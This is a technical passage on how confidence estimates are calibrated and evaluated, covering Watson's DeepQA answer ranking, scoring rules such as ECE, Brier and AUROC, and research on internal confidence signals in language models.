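**Comparison with rivals.** When the answer to a clue should be a country, being a country is stronger evidence for a candidate if only one of 100 candidates is a country than if 60 are. DeepQA therefore added a second version of every score, so that its confidence in a candidate depended partly on the other candidates. To calculate it, DeepQA subtracted the average score of all the candidates for that clue and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. If countries score 1 and everything else scores 0, a country's second score would be about 10 if it were the only country and about 0.8 if it were one of 60.

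Many scorers apply only to some clues. For example, a scorer that compares dates can't score a clue that contains no date. Recording a zero would confuse "no evidence" with "evidence against", and the usual remedy, filling in the average from the training data, hides that the score is missing. DeepQA could instead mark each missing score and learn during training what its absence meant.

DeepQA had separate sets of weights for puzzles, multiple-choice questions, dates, numbers and a few other question types, because evidence that helps with an ordinary clue may be useless for a puzzle. For rare types, a formula with 550 features and few training examples will fit chance patterns in the data, so the team kept fewer features, aiming for about one for every ten training questions. For Final Jeopardy clues, DeepQA first applied the general formula and then used its result as one of the inputs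 to a formula trained on Final Jeopardy clues. The smaller set of Final Jeopardy examples was then needed only to learn how those clues differed from the rest.

Watson ranked its candidate answers in seven phases, each with its own trained formula that could use the results of earlier phases. The first phase kept the best 100 candidates, and a later one kept only five. Removing the hopeless candidates made comparisons with rivals more informative and let the later formulas focus on the differences between good candidates.

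One of the later phases shared evidence between related answers. For a clue about which country a traveler could reach by flying into Sunan International Airport, the right answer was North Korea. But most texts place the airport in Pyongyang, so Pyongyang had stronger support. DeepQA could detect that Pyongyang was not a country but was located in North Korea, and add Pyongyang's scores to the evidence for North Korea. Training determined how much this borrowed evidence counted.

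Together, the additions raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over a single formula, and precision at 70% coverage by 5.9 points. Better handling of missing evidence contributed 2.4 points of the accuracy gain, and the separate question types and successive phases added 1.6. The comparison with rivals added the remaining gain of about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

The larger gain at 70% coverage suggests that the confidence figures improved as well as the answers. On 100 questions, the improved system would get 4.5 more right in total. Accuracy rose 5.9 points on the 70 questions where it was most confident, which is about 4.1 more right answers and leaves only 0.4 for the other 30. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore on questions that Watson would have attempted at 70% coverage.

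### Ninety-four wrong answers for every right one

In the main phases of training, there were about 94 wrong candidate answers for each right one. A formula that ignored the evidence and gave every candidate a confidence of about 1% would fit such data fairly well but would be useless for choosing an answer.

Engineers often deal with this kind of imbalance by making the rare cases count for more. Gondek's team tried several methods and settled on giving each wrong candidate half the weight of a right one, because this gave the best results in their tests. They used this weighting in every phase.

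It should also have made Watson overconfident. Suppose that 100 candidates in the training data have identical scores and 50 of them are right. The best estimate for a candidate like these is 50%. But if each wrong candidate counts only half, the training procedure weighs 50 right candidates against the equivalent of 25 wrong ones, and the figure that fits best is 50/75, or 67%. The odds have doubled from 1:1 to 2:1, and the same happens at every level:

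| Share of candidates that are right | Confidence after half weighting |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 18% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 89% |

This is an inference from the method, and IBM did not report it, but other researchers have worked out the same effect in general. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) gives a formula for how any pair of weights distorts a confidence figure. With Watson's weights, the formula turns 50% into 67%. The researchers tested it on a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The more weight they gave to the rare positive cases, the further the program's confidence figures moved from the true rates, and the distortion closely followed the formula.

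Medical statisticians have found the same problem with other ways of correcting an imbalance. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate the risk that a tumor in or near the ovary was malignant. About one in five tumors in their data was malignant. They evened up the two groups before training, for example by leaving out most of the benign cases. This made the models no better at telling malignant tumors from benign ones, but it made them overstate the odds of malignancy roughly fourfold, about what one would expect from evening up a ratio of four to one. A review from November 2026, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reports that later studies found similar harm with other kinds of machine learning, and that recalibrating the model afterwards did not always repair it.

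In principle, a simple case like the half weight is easy to correct. Doubling the odds adds about 0.69 to E, so subtracting 0.69 from the intercept would undo it. Equivalently, a displayed confidence of c becomes c/(2 − c), which turns 67% back into 50%. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) gives an equivalent correction for training data with some of the common cases removed, along with a warning that it may work poorly if the model has other errors.

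Gondek and colleagues describe no such correction. The later phases would not have supplied one by accident, since they used the half weight too. (Nor would they have doubled the odds again and again, because each phase fits its results to the answer key afresh.)

Without correction, answers Watson gave at 50% confidence should have been right only about a third of the time. Buzzing in with such an answer on a $1,000 clue would lose about $333 on average. But Tesauro and colleagues say that Watson was only slightly overconfident near 50%, which doesn't fit an error of that size. IBM may have corrected the figures in a step that the paper leaves out, or other errors in the formula may have offset this one, but the published papers don't show which.

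Gondek's team could not have detected the problem with the measures it reported, accuracy and precision at 70% coverage, because both depend only on the order of the confidence figures. Doubling all the odds leaves that order unchanged. The error would matter only when Watson compared its confidence with a fixed threshold or used it to choose a bet.

### Only as good as the past clues

The weights summarize which evidence pointed to right answers on 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* clues. They can be wrong for a single unusual clue, as when Watson gave little weight to the category "U.S. Cities" and answered "Toronto". They can be wrong much more often for a different kind of question, because the same evidence may then be a better or worse sign of a right answer.

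Watson could adjust slightly to new *Jeopardy!* categories during a game by learning from the correct answers that the host revealed. Tesauro and colleagues report that its accuracy improved by about 4% from the first clue in a category to the last. This was not a way to prepare Watson for another subject.

IBM tested a bigger change in 2008, using questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which ran a research competition for question-answering systems. TREC questions are worded much more simply than *Jeopardy!* clues, yet DeepQA got only about 35% of them right, while it was getting more than half of *Jeopardy!* clues right. The team then trained the final ranking on TREC questions and added some components from older systems built for that competition, and accuracy rose above 60%. They repeated the experiment in 2010 with a better version of DeepQA, and accuracy rose from 51%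 to 67%.

Some of the improvement came from the added components, so the experiments don't show how much came from the new weights. The experiments also measured only accuracy. But the same formula ranked the answers and estimated confidence, so weights that often put the wrong TREC answer first probably gave unreliable confidence figures too.

When IBM turned to medicine, Watson again needed sample questions and correct answers from the new field to learn suitable weights, according to slides on the project published by NIST, the US standards agency. The slides list 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz competition run by the American College of Physicians. A typical question describes symptoms and asks for the name of the syndrome. Medical textbooks could supply new candidate answers and evidence, but they could not show how often a given pattern of scores had led to a right answer.

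## How can confidence figures be checked?

A single answer can refute a confidence figure only if the figure is 0% or 100%. Foster and Hart (2022) point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that one day's weather cannot prove a 70% forecast of rain wrong, but a long series of days with that forecast can, if it rains on far more or far fewer than 70% of them.

The series has to be long because chance can distort the success rate in a short one. If a calibrated system gives 100 answers at 70% confidence, between 61 and 79 of them will usually be right, so a tester who counts 65 learns little about whether the system is overconfident. With 1,000 answers, the usual range narrows to between 67% and 73%, and a success rate of 65% would be good evidence of overconfidence.

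### Grouping the answers

Few tests include 1,000 answers at exactly 70%, so testers group answers with similar confidence into ranges called bins. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists do this with people's forecasts. They sort the forecasts into ten bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), work out how often the event happened in each bin, and plot that frequency against the middle of the bin. This plot is called a reliability diagram. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal line where the two numbers are equal, and points below the line mean the forecasts were too high.

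Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, published an early table of this kind, based on 85 rain forecasts:

| Forecast chance of rain | How often it rained |
| --- | --- |
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

It rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, so the forecasts were informative. But above the lowest bin they were much too high, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

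Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a reliability diagram to one number. For each bin, the tester takes the gap between average confidence and success rate, ignoring its direction. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in bin b − success rate in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and Σ means adding up over all the bins. A made-up set of 50 answers shows how it works:

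| Confidence | Answers | Right | Success rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10 points |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15 points |

The ECE is (10 × 10 + 20 × 5 + 20 × 15) / 50, or 10 percentage points. Average confidence is 74% and 68% of the answers are right, so overconfidence is 6 points. This is smaller than the ECE because the underconfidence at 50% cancels part of the overconfidence at 70% and 90%. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) report both measures in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* because ECE doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident.

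Fifty answers are too few for this result to mean much. A perfectly calibrated system that gave the same numbers of answers at 50%, 70% and 90% would average an ECE of about 7.7 points from chance alone. ECE is almost never zero in a small test because chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. With 5,000 answers, chance would contribute only about 0.8 points.

### Scoring one answer at a time

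Brier's own score needs no bins. Write c for the confidence, as a number from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty for the answer is (c − y)², and the Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. (Brier's original version added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which makes it twice as large for a yes-or-no event.)

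Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. Suppose that an answer has probability p of being right and the system reports c. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The system can't change p(1 − p) by reporting a different figure. The other term, (c − p)², is zero if the system reports the true probability and positive otherwise. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the system reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 90%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

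A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the true probability. Suppose instead that the penalty were the absolute difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 100% would give 0.30, so the system would do best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that this linear score is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

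The logarithmic score is proper too. Its penalty is −ln(c) for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
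| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

Under the logarithmic score, a single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes a system's average infinitely bad, however good its other answers are. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both widely used. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score.

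Gneiting and Raftery describe a result that helps in choosing between the Brier score and the logarithmic score. People act on a confidence figure at different thresholds, and each loses something when the figure leads to a wrong decision. The Brier score is in effect an average of these losses over people whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The logarithmic score gives much more weight to people with thresholds near 0 or 100%, so it suits uses where the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters, such as deciding whether an answer can go unchecked when a mistake would do serious harm.

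### Same accuracy, same calibration, different scores

The two calibrated systems described earlier each get 70% of questions right. One always shows 70% confidence, while the other shows 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the rest. Both have an ECE of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The second averages 0.09 on its 90% answers and 0.25 on its 50% answers, for a Brier score of 0.17.

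Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three parts that explain the difference:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose a system uses several confidence values. It shows the value c_k on n_k of its N answers, and a share s_k of those are right. Its overall success rate is s.

- Reliability is Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − s_k)². It measures calibration error, so despite its name a lower value is better.
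- Resolution is Σ (n_k / N)(s_k − s)². It is high when different confidence values go with very different success rates.
- Uncertainty is s(1 − s). It depends only on how often the system is right overall.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the same parts by comparing three sets of figures for the same answers: the original figures, a corrected set that replaces each figure with the success rate observed at that figure, and a constant set that gives every answer the overall success rate. Reliability is how much the correction improves the Brier score. Resolution is how much better the corrected figures score than the constant ones, and uncertainty is the constant figures' score.

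Both systems have an uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and a reliability term of zero. The constant system has a resolution of zero, so it scores 0.21. In the system with two levels, each group's success rate is 20 percentage points from the average, which gives a resolution of 0.2² = 0.04 and a score of 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17.

If that system showed 100% instead of 90% and 80% instead of 50%, its resolution would still be 0.04, but its reliability term would rise to 0.05. Its Brier score would rise to 0.22, slightly worse than the score for always showing 70%.

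AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If a system always shows 70%, every comparison is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random figures. Per 100 questions, the system with two levels has 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones at 90%, and 25 of each at 50%. Its 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 70 × 30 = 2,100 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,125 of them, and 850 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 850/2) / 2,100, or about 0.74.

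| Confidence shown | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 100% or 80%, on the same answers | 20 points | 0.22 | 0.74 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the figures, so a system that showed 51% on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor resolution. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always improve reliability in principle, but cannot improve resolution. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show that forecasts can be corrected as they come in. Their method replaces each forecast of 70%, for example, with how often the event happened after earlier forecasts of 70%. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error, whatever the events turn out to be. A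 tester who estimates the benefit from a single set of past answers should expect somewhat less on new ones. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* shows that such estimates are too optimistic, because the correction also fits chance patterns in that set.

Murphy's uncertainty term complicates comparisons of Brier scores between question-answering systems. The term is the same for two weather forecasters predicting the same rain, but it can differ between two systems answering the same questions because it depends on each system's success rate. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate that blind guessing on four-option questions, with an honest 25% confidence each time, scores 0.1875. Lower is better, so the guesser beats a system that is right 70% of the time and always shows 70%,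 which scores 0.21, even though the guesser is less useful. A Brier score therefore needs the success rate beside it, and preferably the reliability and resolution terms.

Other proper scores can be split in a similar way. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a forecasting method that becomes calibrated by the Brier measure also becomes calibrated under every other proper score whose penalty has an upper limit, which excludes the logarithmic score. They also construct two perfectly calibrated sets of forecasts, so their scores differ only because of discrimination. The set with the better Brier score does worse on another proper score. If two systems are close, the choice of score may decide which one ranks higher.

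### Calibration without knowledge

Under the standard definition, which comes from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), forecasts are calibrated if they agree with frequencies in the long run. Dawid notes that someone who gave the long-term frequency of rain as their forecast every day would meet this definition.

In the paper's main theorem, Dawid proves that a forecaster who follows the laws of probability and learns each result before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. He regards this as a serious problem for the theory, because real forecasters are seldom well calibrated and would be foolish to feel certain of it. In practice, even consistent probabilities need to be compared with results.

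Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can pass a calibration check without knowing anything about the subject. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which may choose any sequence of events. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can lose, because if it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%, for example, every forecast is badly wrong. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random can become as well calibrated as desired, whatever Nature does.

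Foster and Hart's 2022 work on forecast-hedging includes a simple method for yes-or-no events. A program that forecasts rain keeps a tally, for each figure it has used, of how many more rainy days followed than the figure implied. Suppose the 40% forecasts have had three rainy days too many and the 50% forecasts one too few. The program then picks between the two at random, 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, so that the past errors balance (1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1). Whether or not it rains, the next result should then add very little to the accumulated error on average. Over time, the average calibration error shrinks to a small amount that depends on the spacing between the figures.

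The program never uses information about tomorrow's weather, which is why Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting". A question-answering system could do the same if someone told it after each question whether it had been right. Its confidence figures would become calibrated even if it chose them without looking at the question. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart conclude that one should test expertise with the Brier score, not with calibration alone.

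They still think calibration is worth having, because it lets people use a forecast without first studying the forecaster. In one of their examples, a large online retailer's old sales forecasts were uncalibrated, and the staff who placed orders had learned to buy more than forecast. When the retailer switched to a calibrated and much more accurate model, it lost money until those staff stopped making the old adjustment.

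### How good results can mislead

The choice of bins can hide errors. Suppose that half of the answers in a bin from 60% to 70% have 61% confidence and are right 69% of the time, while the other half have 69% confidence and are right 61% of the time. Average confidence and success rate are both 65%, so the bin adds nothing to the expected calibration error. Yet every confidence figure is off by 8 points, and the answers with higher confidence are right less often. Narrower bins would reveal this, but they hold fewer answers, so their success rates vary more by chance.

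Testers can check whether the result holds when they change the bins, or use a smoothed version of ECE without sharp boundaries. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use both smoothed and ordinary ECE. Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins plus a separate one for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. The Brier score doesn't depend on bins, since it uses each figure as given, but Murphy's three parts of the score do. Siegert explains that if bins combine different figures, the parts generally no longer add up to the original Brier score, unless testers calculate them as differences between scores.

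A system can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on particular kinds of question. Suppose it shows 80% confidence on every question but is right on 95% of history questions and 65% of science questions. With equal numbers of each, its ECE is zero, but 80% is too high for someone who asks only about science. Michael and colleagues found a pattern like this in language models, which were overconfident on average but underconfident on easy tests. Calculating ECE and overconfidence separately for each kind of question shows these differences.

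Dawid's theorem covers any group of cases that the tester chooses before knowing the results, such as all the days that follow a rainy day. A forecaster who always gives the overall frequency of rain will give too low a figure on those days if rain tends to last from one day to the next. Choosing cases after seeing the results would be unfair, because the tester could pick only the failures. Even with groups fixed in advance, a tester who checks dozens of small groups should expect a few to look bad by chance.

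A system can also lose its calibration on a new set of questions if they are harder than those in the test and its confidence doesn't fall as much as its accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics questions but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Testers can't detect this from an ECE calculated on the old questions. They need a sample of the new questions, with correct answers, and should compare average confidence with the success rate on each set before combining the sets.

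If testers leave out the questions a system refuses to answer, a system that refuses the hardest ones will look better than one that attempts everything. On a four-option test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead count each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Where refusing is a legitimate choice, as in *Jeopardy!*, a tester can report coverage, the share of questions answered, alongside the other measures.

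Most tests check only a system's top answer, which would leave two of the three figures on Watson's panel unchecked. Suppose a system regularly gives its three candidates 60%, 30% and 10%, but they are right 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero, and the errors in the other two figures don't affect its Brier score. Brier's original score detects these errors because it covers every outcome. It averages 0.62 for this system and would average 0.54 if the system swapped its last two figures. The logarithmic score also detects them if the tester applies it to the probability given to whichever candidate was right.

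Scores for a whole list of options assume that the confidence figures add up to 100%, which Watson's often did not. For a panel like Watson's, a tester can treat each candidate as a separate yes-or-no question. If the figures are well calibrated, about 30% of all the candidates shown at about 30% will be right, whatever their rank.

### What "correct" means for a long answer

All of these measures require a clear rule for what counts as correct. *Jeopardy!* usually has one, but a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, with some statements right and others wrong. Suppose a short biography makes ten factual claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. A system that reports 90% confidence is well calibrated if "correct" means that a typical claim is true. It is badly overconfident if "correct" means that the whole biography is free of errors, because the chance of that is only about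 35% (0.9^10), assuming the errors are independent.

A correct answer therefore has to be defined before the confidence figure is given. Michael and colleagues do this in a test where language models estimate the age at which a person will die. Each question specifies a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the model gives its confidence that the estimate will fall within it. The same estimate deserves much more confidence with a margin of 20 years than with a margin of 1. The check is unusually direct because official life tables give the true probability for each estimate, so the researchers can compare a single confidence figure with that probability instead of grouping many answers.

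A tester can split a long factual answer into separate claims, each with its own confidence, and then use ECE, the Brier score and AUROC as usual. The results depend on how the tester divides the text, since a long list of obvious facts can outweigh one serious mistake. They also don't reflect important facts the answer left out.

The system could also report a single figure for the share of its claims that are true. The Brier penalty still works if y is the true share instead of 0 or 1, because the expected penalty is lowest when the system reports the share it expects. AUROC doesn't apply directly, since it needs answers that are either right or wrong. A tester could set a pass mark, such as "no false claims", and ask for the probability of meeting it. Every measure can then be used, but an answer with one trivial slip counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

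Long answers are also harder to grade, and grading mistakes distort the results. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time and always reports 98% confidence, but the grader gives the wrong verdict on 5% of answers, whether they are right or wrong. The measured success rate will be about 93%, and a perfectly calibrated system will appear overconfident by almost 5 points. Using a different score doesn't remove this error, so the tester has to estimate how often the grader is wrong, for example by having experts regrade a random sample.

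## Do language models hold information about whether they are right?

IBM built a separate formula into Watson to estimate its confidence, but language models have no such part. They write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and nothing in that process requires an estimate of whether the finished answer is correct. Researchers have still found several internal signals that help predict whether it is. They read these signals from a model's probabilities, its repeated answers, or its activations, which are the numbers it calculates while processing text. Internal signals differ from stated confidence, which the model writes in its reply.

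### The probability of the words

Before producing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. For a longer answer, researchers can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but this gives long answers low scores just for being long, so they often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

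This signal takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to calculate the probabilities anyway. Many companies don't let users see them, though. The signal can also separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia questions with Google's Gemma 3 27B.

A language model's calibration gets worse when developers turn it into a chatbot. They first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models before and after this second stage, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The expected calibration error of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points, and that of Gemma 3 27B from 10.3 to 24.5.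 Across the six models, the average rise was 15.8 points, even though the models got more questions right.

Another problem with free-form answers is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's Canberra" 30%, "The capital is Canberra" 20% and "Sydney" 10%. No single wording has a probability above 40%, but the model gives the right answer 90% of the time.

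Word probabilities also measure how predictable the text is, which is different from whether it is true. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can assign high probability to every word of something it has made up. A model trained to say "I don't know" may also give those words high probability, so its refusals look like confident answers. On requests for citations, answers with higher word probabilities were less likely to be correct.

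A model can give the right answer a substantial probability even when it answers wrongly. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), nine Qwen and Llama models gave the correct concept a probability of at least 20% in 16% to 47% of the cases they answered wrongly. A panel like Watson's would have shown the right answer in those cases as the second or third bar.

### Agreement among repeated answers

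Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this variation to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

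Their method has three steps. The model answers the question ten times. A second language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, one calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how scattered the answers are:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and Σ means adding up over the groups. Suppose that the ten answers about sotorasib came out like this, each in a different wording:

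| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KRAS G12C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. Without grouping by meaning, the ten wordings would count as ten different answers and give 2.30, which would overstate the model's uncertainty.

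(This is the simple version, which counts answers. The full version weights them by their word probabilities, and performed about equally well.)

Entropy is not a confidence figure, so turning 0.80 into a percentage would require checking how often past answers with similar entropy were right.

In 2024, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from word probabilities without grouping. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old. Podolak and Verma later found, in *Read Your Own Mind*, that semantic entropy was also reliable for DeepSeek R1-32B, a newer model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model's stated confidence was regularly too high, but it improved greatly when the model was made to reason at length before answering. They suggest that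 long reasoning, like repeated sampling, lets the model explore more of the answers it might give.

The method requires generating ten answers instead of one, then comparing them. It can also group answers incorrectly. In one of Farquhar's examples, some answers gave the exact date when a television service launched and another gave only the year. The method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

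A more serious weakness of semantic entropy is that it can miss an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy with five answers per question on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, while classifiers that read the model's activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the same test.

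*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how common consistent failure can be. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It was right all ten times on 48% of them and wrong all ten times on 36%. Cacioli reports an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 for this consistency signal, but seems to have calculated it from the number of correct answers among the ten, which requires the answer key. Someone without the key can see only whether the answers agree, and agreement alone can't distinguish a repeated wrong answer from a repeated right one.

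### The probability of "true"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a check that takes less computation. The model first proposes an answer, then is shown the question and that answer and asked whether the answer is true. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the reply "True", called P(True). This adds only one short step, but again requires access to the model's probabilities.

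The larger models of 2022 were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, gave encouraging results on open questions. Models were also trained to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

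Later results have been less encouraging. In 2024 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy, though it seemed to improve in larger models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the training that turns a language model into a chatbot harms P(True) too. For Gemma 3 27B, it raised the calibration error from 4.3 to 31.8 points. They asked about all four options for each question, so these figures include answers the model would not have chosen.

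They also found that P(True) depends on whether an answer is presented as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. For the same answer, P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Presenting it as the user's lowered the calibration error by 9.8 points. The answer is equally likely to be correct either way, so P(True) partly reflects the layout of the conversation.

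### Classifiers that read activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Researchers can record the activations for many questions, mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the mark from the activations. The probe is usually a logistic regression, the same formula that Watson used to turn evidence scores into confidence.

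This requires access to the model's internals and an answer key for the training questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used 600 training questions per subject. Logistic regression gave the best calibration, because more complex classifiers fitted chance patterns in such a small sample.

Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.554, hardly better than chance, while the entropy of its word probabilities reached 0.701. Probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token they read, and did best in the middle layers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a similar difference between probes and stated confidence in multi-step work. A probe could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence reflected little more than whether the result looked plausible.

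Like Watson's formula, a probe can become unreliable on questions unlike those it was trained on. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets. Semantic entropy needed no training.

### Two directions in the activations

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated why stated confidence is so poor when probes can predict right answers so well. They studied three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They treated the activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe's weights define a direction in this space, and the probe's prediction rises as the point moves in that direction.

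They first trained a probe to predict how often each model answered a question correctly, using the activations just before the model began to answer. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the prompt did not mention confidence. In Qwen, the activations' position along the probe's direction had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model was right.

A second prompt told the model not to solve the problem, only to state how confident it was that it could. Another probe, trained to predict the figure the model would write, explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions, compared with 55% for accuracy.

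The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every layer, with a cosine below 0.04 (identical directions have a cosine of 1, and perpendicular ones 0). Random directions in a space this large are also nearly perpendicular, so these two were about as unrelated as a random pair. When Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the remaining activations still predicted stated confidence almost as well as before.

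The angle depends partly on the method. The researchers also found each direction by subtracting one average activation from another, such as the average at low stated confidence from the average at high. The cosine between these directions reached 0.26, a weak alignment. When the prompt asked for both a confidence figure and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions were partly opposed. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and think solving the problem disturbs the confidence estimate. But the reasoning itself can't have caused the change, because their prompt asked for the figure before the solution and they read the activations before the model had written either.

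They then tested whether the confidence direction affects what a model writes. They asked each question with eleven different instructions, some telling the model to be cautious and others telling it to trust its own ability, and compared the activations when the model stated high confidence with those when it stated low confidence. They used the average difference as a steering vector, which can be added to or subtracted from the model's activations as it writes. Adding it raised Mistral's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. A vector made from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on trivia questions, strongly in Llama and Mistral but weakly in Qwen.

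Finally, they combined the two directions. For each question, the accuracy probe estimated how likely the model was to be right, and a program chose the amount of steering that would bring the stated figure to that level. They averaged 50 steered figures per question and compared them with the model's actual success rate. Calibration error on the mathematics problems fell sharply:

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
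| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

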